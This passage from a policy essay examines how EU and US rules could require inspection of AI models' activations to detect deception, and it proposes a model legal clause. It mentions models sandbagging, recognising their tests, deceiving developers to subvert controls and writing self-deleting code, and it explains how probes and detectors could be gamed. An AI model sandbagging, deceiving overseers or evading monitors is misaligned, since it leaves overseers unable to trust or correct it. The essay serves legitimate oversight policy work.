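Other parts of Appendix 3 could push companies further. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test. A regulator could reasonably ask how a company established this for a model that often recognised its tests. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, for bringing out a model's capabilities and propensities and for minimising the risk of deception, such as sandbagging. Fine-tuning exposed sandbagging better than any other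 method in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, so a company that had only prompted its model would struggle to meet this standard. The argument that the standard also requires reading activations is weaker, because methods that do so have a more mixed record, but it could become stronger without any change to the text, since the standard rises with the state of the art.

Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, but these do not have to follow Appendix 3. The appendix therefore does not guarantee anyone access to activations before employees start using a new model.

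### The Commission's own powers

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. It may do so to check a company's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article allows access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It is unclear whether this lets the Commission examine activations.

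The access listed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) includes model weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Reading activations inspects that state, and steering modifies it. The Commission may request every level of access that the company's own employees have, and may require the company to switch off logging that would record the tests. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

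In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A worrying reading from a probe would not be enough unless the Commission could connect it to a breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

Companies must comply when the Commission uses these powers, but the Commission does not have to use them, so a company can release a model that no official has examined. The Commission may also have difficulty finding experts. Before appointing one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but several of the organisations with the most relevant experience, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, have recent agreements with OpenAI.

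### Industry objections in Europe

The broadest objection is Google's 2021 claim that testing inputs and outputs is always better than access to source code. This is not an argument against access to weights and activations, which the 2026 regulation lists separately from source code. Google had a point about source code, because the program that runs a language model is fairly generic and most of what distinguishes one model from another is in the weights. Someone could read the whole program and learn little about whether the model deceives its users.

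Developers also worry about theft and trade secrets. The European rules address these concerns through conditions on access. Under the Code, outside evaluators need suitable security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The Commission's experts have a similar duty. These conditions reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it.

Another objection is that inspection methods are too immature for a rule to prescribe. The Code is consistent with this view because it provides for access and lets evaluators choose their methods. The Commission took a similar approach to its own powers. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the draft regulation already listed access to weights and the ability to inspect and modify a running system. The Commission kept both after the public consultation.

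### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. A company could comply with either law by describing only behavioural tests. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing the AI models it uses and security requirements for those it buys, but does not make examining a model's activations a condition of purchase.

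California's incident-reporting rules require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act contains a similar definition, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Deception is often hard to tell from confusion in a transcript, and evidence from activations could help, as it did when Claude Mythos Preview wrote code that deleted itself. But the reporting duty also gives developers a reason not to inspect their models, because inspection will uncover more deceptions to report.

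The federal government's pre-release reviews focus on capability. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* called for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability. Developers of models above a secret threshold can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

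Hacking skill can be tested without examining a model's activations, and the order does not call for any test of whether a model would attack without permission. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it, so the public could not check what the testing involved.

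The Commerce Department's testing centre has separate agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often on versions of models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need only ordinary queries to use these versions.

These reviews may be less voluntary than the order suggests. In June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this turned the voluntary framework into an emerging de facto licensing system. If so, companies need the government's approval but have no public standard for what evidence would earn it.

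Critics also question the government's independence. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, and recommends using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the administration had asked officials at the Commerce Department's centre to report informally to a White House office. An inspection rule would have the same problem, because the meaning of an internal signal is often disputable and a regulator under political pressure could choose the convenient interpretation.

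### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

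The accord allows inspection of a model's internals but does not require it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not specify a single testing method or create a common auditor. An auditor could therefore approve a company's monitoring without examining any of the model's activations. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards are the obvious next place to add a commitment to inspect internals.

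Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would check the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Models must meet government standards |
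| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act fits internal inspection best, because its evaluators would work inside the company and test a model before employees used it. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time given that the latest Claude models are already much better than their predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning.

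States may keep the power to require inspection even if Congress does not. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revision that would allow more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

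### Anthropic's lapsed commitment

Anthropic made an unusually explicit promise about inspection in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with deadlines. In the May 2026 version, it promised that by 1 October its alignment assessments would incorporate findings from interpretability research. It would also test its methods on intentionally misaligned models and publish the findings in system cards or risk reports.

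On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability was now an important part of these assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. It said it had also used models with deliberately planted flaws to challenge its arguments about alignment, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. The only part it explicitly promised to continue was keeping its public constitution, the statement of how Claude should behave, up to date with the one used in training.

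Anthropic largely kept the promise to use interpretability, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November again included such evidence. It fell short on validation, which outsiders most need to judge that evidence. Now that the goal is retired, the roadmap no longer commits Anthropic to inspect its next model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still includes interpretability in the plans for models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic can change that policy too, so it could stop inspecting its models at any time, even though the practice is well established.

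The roadmap also has a newer goal on outside access. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. By 15 December, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such work, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Amodei's argument for disclosure

Amodei wanted AI "brain scans" to become part of testing, but in 2025 he opposed requiring them by law, "at least at this stage". He argued that the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He hoped this would start a "race to the top", because companies could learn from one another and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

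His objection to a mandate was right at the time. A legislator in early 2025 might well have required sparse autoencoders, which were prominent and had produced impressive demonstrations. Google DeepMind soon found that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Under such a law, companies would have had to keep building large dictionaries of features, using staff who were also needed for better methods.

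The objection that it is unclear what a law could require is weaker now, because a law could require an answer to a much narrower question than whether a model is safe. For example, it could require testers to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and check whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic has done with several models. These tests give rough answers.

Disclosure has also worked less well than Amodei hoped. OpenAI still publishes much less about its inspections than Anthropic does, so there is little sign of a race between them. Even Anthropic's figures on test awareness in Mythos 5.2 were hard to interpret.

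Anthropic's own position has also changed. In its May roadmap, the company described a "regulatory ladder" in which transparency and basic oversight suit today's models, while more capable models need more rigorous external testing and deeper government oversight. Amodei's argument is still a strong reason not to require a particular tool or a passing score on a general scan, but it does not rule out requiring companies to investigate a stated question and let outsiders check the answer.

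### Four ways to word a requirement

A rule could name an inspection method, set a result that the developer must achieve, require disclosure of what the developer inspected, or guarantee access to outside evaluators. Each has different weaknesses:

| Form of rule | How easily a developer could game it | How quickly it would become outdated | How easily a regulator could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
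| Name a method | Easily, because the developer knows the test in advance | Quickly | Easily, by checking that the developer carried it out |
| Set a result | Less easily, unless the developer also designs the test | Slowly | With difficulty, because few relevant results are measurable |
| Require disclosure | Easily, by inspecting little or reporting selectively | Slowly | Easily for missing reports, with difficulty for incomplete ones |
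| Guarantee access | Less easily, though delays and restrictions are possible | Slowly, if access keeps pace with what employees have | Fairly easily, because evaluators can complain |

If a rule required a linear probe for deception, a developer could train one on obvious lies, run it on every transcript and truthfully report that it had complied. The developer could also train the model until the probe no longer flagged its transcripts. Writers at Policy Gradients, an AI policy newsletter, favour licensing outside verifiers over writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practices change. Anthropic's experience supports their view. The company tried systematically checking its training data against its constitution, but the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic stopped running it routinely, which it could not have done if a law had required the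 check.

Requiring a result avoids this problem but creates another. The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure that risk precisely enough to settle a dispute. A company could defend almost any release with an optimistic estimate, and the regulator could counter only with its own estimate.

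A narrower result would be easier to check, but a developer could still game it. Suppose a rule requires evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a method detects at least half of planted flaws. With ten flaws, a score of 8 is not enough, because the interval begins at 44%. A score of 9 is enough, because the interval begins at about 55%. A detector that really catches only half of such flaws would score at least 9 with a probability of

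(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024 ≈ 1.1%

If the developer tried 20 such detectors and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0107)²⁰ ≈ 19%

The developer could then report only the successful attempt, so the rule would have to cover every attempt. Someone else would also have to choose the flaws, because the developer could otherwise plant ten easy ones.

A disclosure rule imposes little burden and works with any method. Its main weakness is that a company with nothing to report can comply in one sentence. It also puts the companies that look hardest at a disadvantage, because they will publish the most alarming findings. A law can reduce these problems by requiring every developer to answer the same questions, including which signs of deception it looked for and which model versions it examined. Readers could then at least see which questions a developer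 had not answered.

Guaranteed access gives someone other than the developer a chance to find the problem, but the requirement needs to define "access". Cybersecurity Dive reported that a June draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader federal bill, would have given licensed verifiers "sufficient access". A company and its verifier could disagree about what is sufficient, as OpenAI and Apollo have. The EU regulation is clearer because it uses employees' access as a benchmark. Even full access has no effect on a release if the evaluators lack time, find nothing they can interpret, or have no power to delay it.

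The best rule would guarantee access to the model, require disclosure, and require an investigation of a specific question. It should not specify which inspection method to use. It should set numerical targets only for testing the method on models with deliberately planted flaws, where the correct answers are known.

### A model clause

The following clause applies this approach. It is meant for a law or a binding code that would define its terms and penalties.

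> 1. Before a covered model enters wide internal use, and again before its public release, the developer must examine or alter its activations or weights to investigate whether its behaviour in safety tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour in use.
> 2. The developer may choose the method. Before using it, the developer must measure its detection and false alarm rates on models with planted flaws and on sound models, and file with the regulator the results that will trigger further investigation.
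> 3. If the method produces one of those results, the developer must not move the model to wide internal use or public release until it has completed the investigation and recorded why it is safe to proceed.
> 4. An independent evaluator must check the findings before public release, or within 90 days of the start of wide internal use if that is earlier. The evaluator must have at least 20 working days and the same access as the developer's inspectors, and in every case must have access to activations and fine-tuning.
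> 5. The developer must give the regulator all results, including failed methods and missed flaws, and publish a summary.

Several parts of the clause would cause trouble in practice:

- "Covered model" needs a trigger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can check such a figure, but better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less computing. A capability score would track the danger more closely and would be easier to dispute.
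- "Wide internal use" invites evasion. A company could give a model to 20 engineers and let it run thousands of agents. The definition should therefore count what the model can reach as well as how many people use it.
- Paragraph 1 asks a question that current methods can answer only in part. A developer could run a weak experiment and report that the answer is uncertain. The clause makes the developer look, but it cannot make the method informative.
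- The developer sets its own triggers and could set them so high that nothing would reach them. The regulator should be able to reject them before the inspection, which requires staff who understand the methods.
- Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A developer that did well on them could gain more credit than its method deserves.
- The clause does not say who decides that an investigation is complete. Unless the law names someone outside the product and training teams, managers who want to release the model could end the hold themselves.
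- The independent evaluator may depend on the developer for future work. A public fund or a levy on all developers would weaken that dependence, and the regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list.
- The 90-day limit covers models that a company never releases, but employees could use a faulty model for three months before an outsider examined it. An earlier deadline would shorten this period and leave less time to build the tools.
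- Publishing too much about a detector could help developers train models to pass it. The summary should describe its error rates and findings, while the regulator keeps the test cases confidential.

In the EU, the clause could clarify "as appropriate" by specifying when evaluators need activations. Signatories of the White House accord could adopt the clause in their minimum standards in January, but the accord gives no regulator the power to receive the filings or enforce a hold. The board committee and the outside auditor, who would be paid by the company, would have to take on both tasks.
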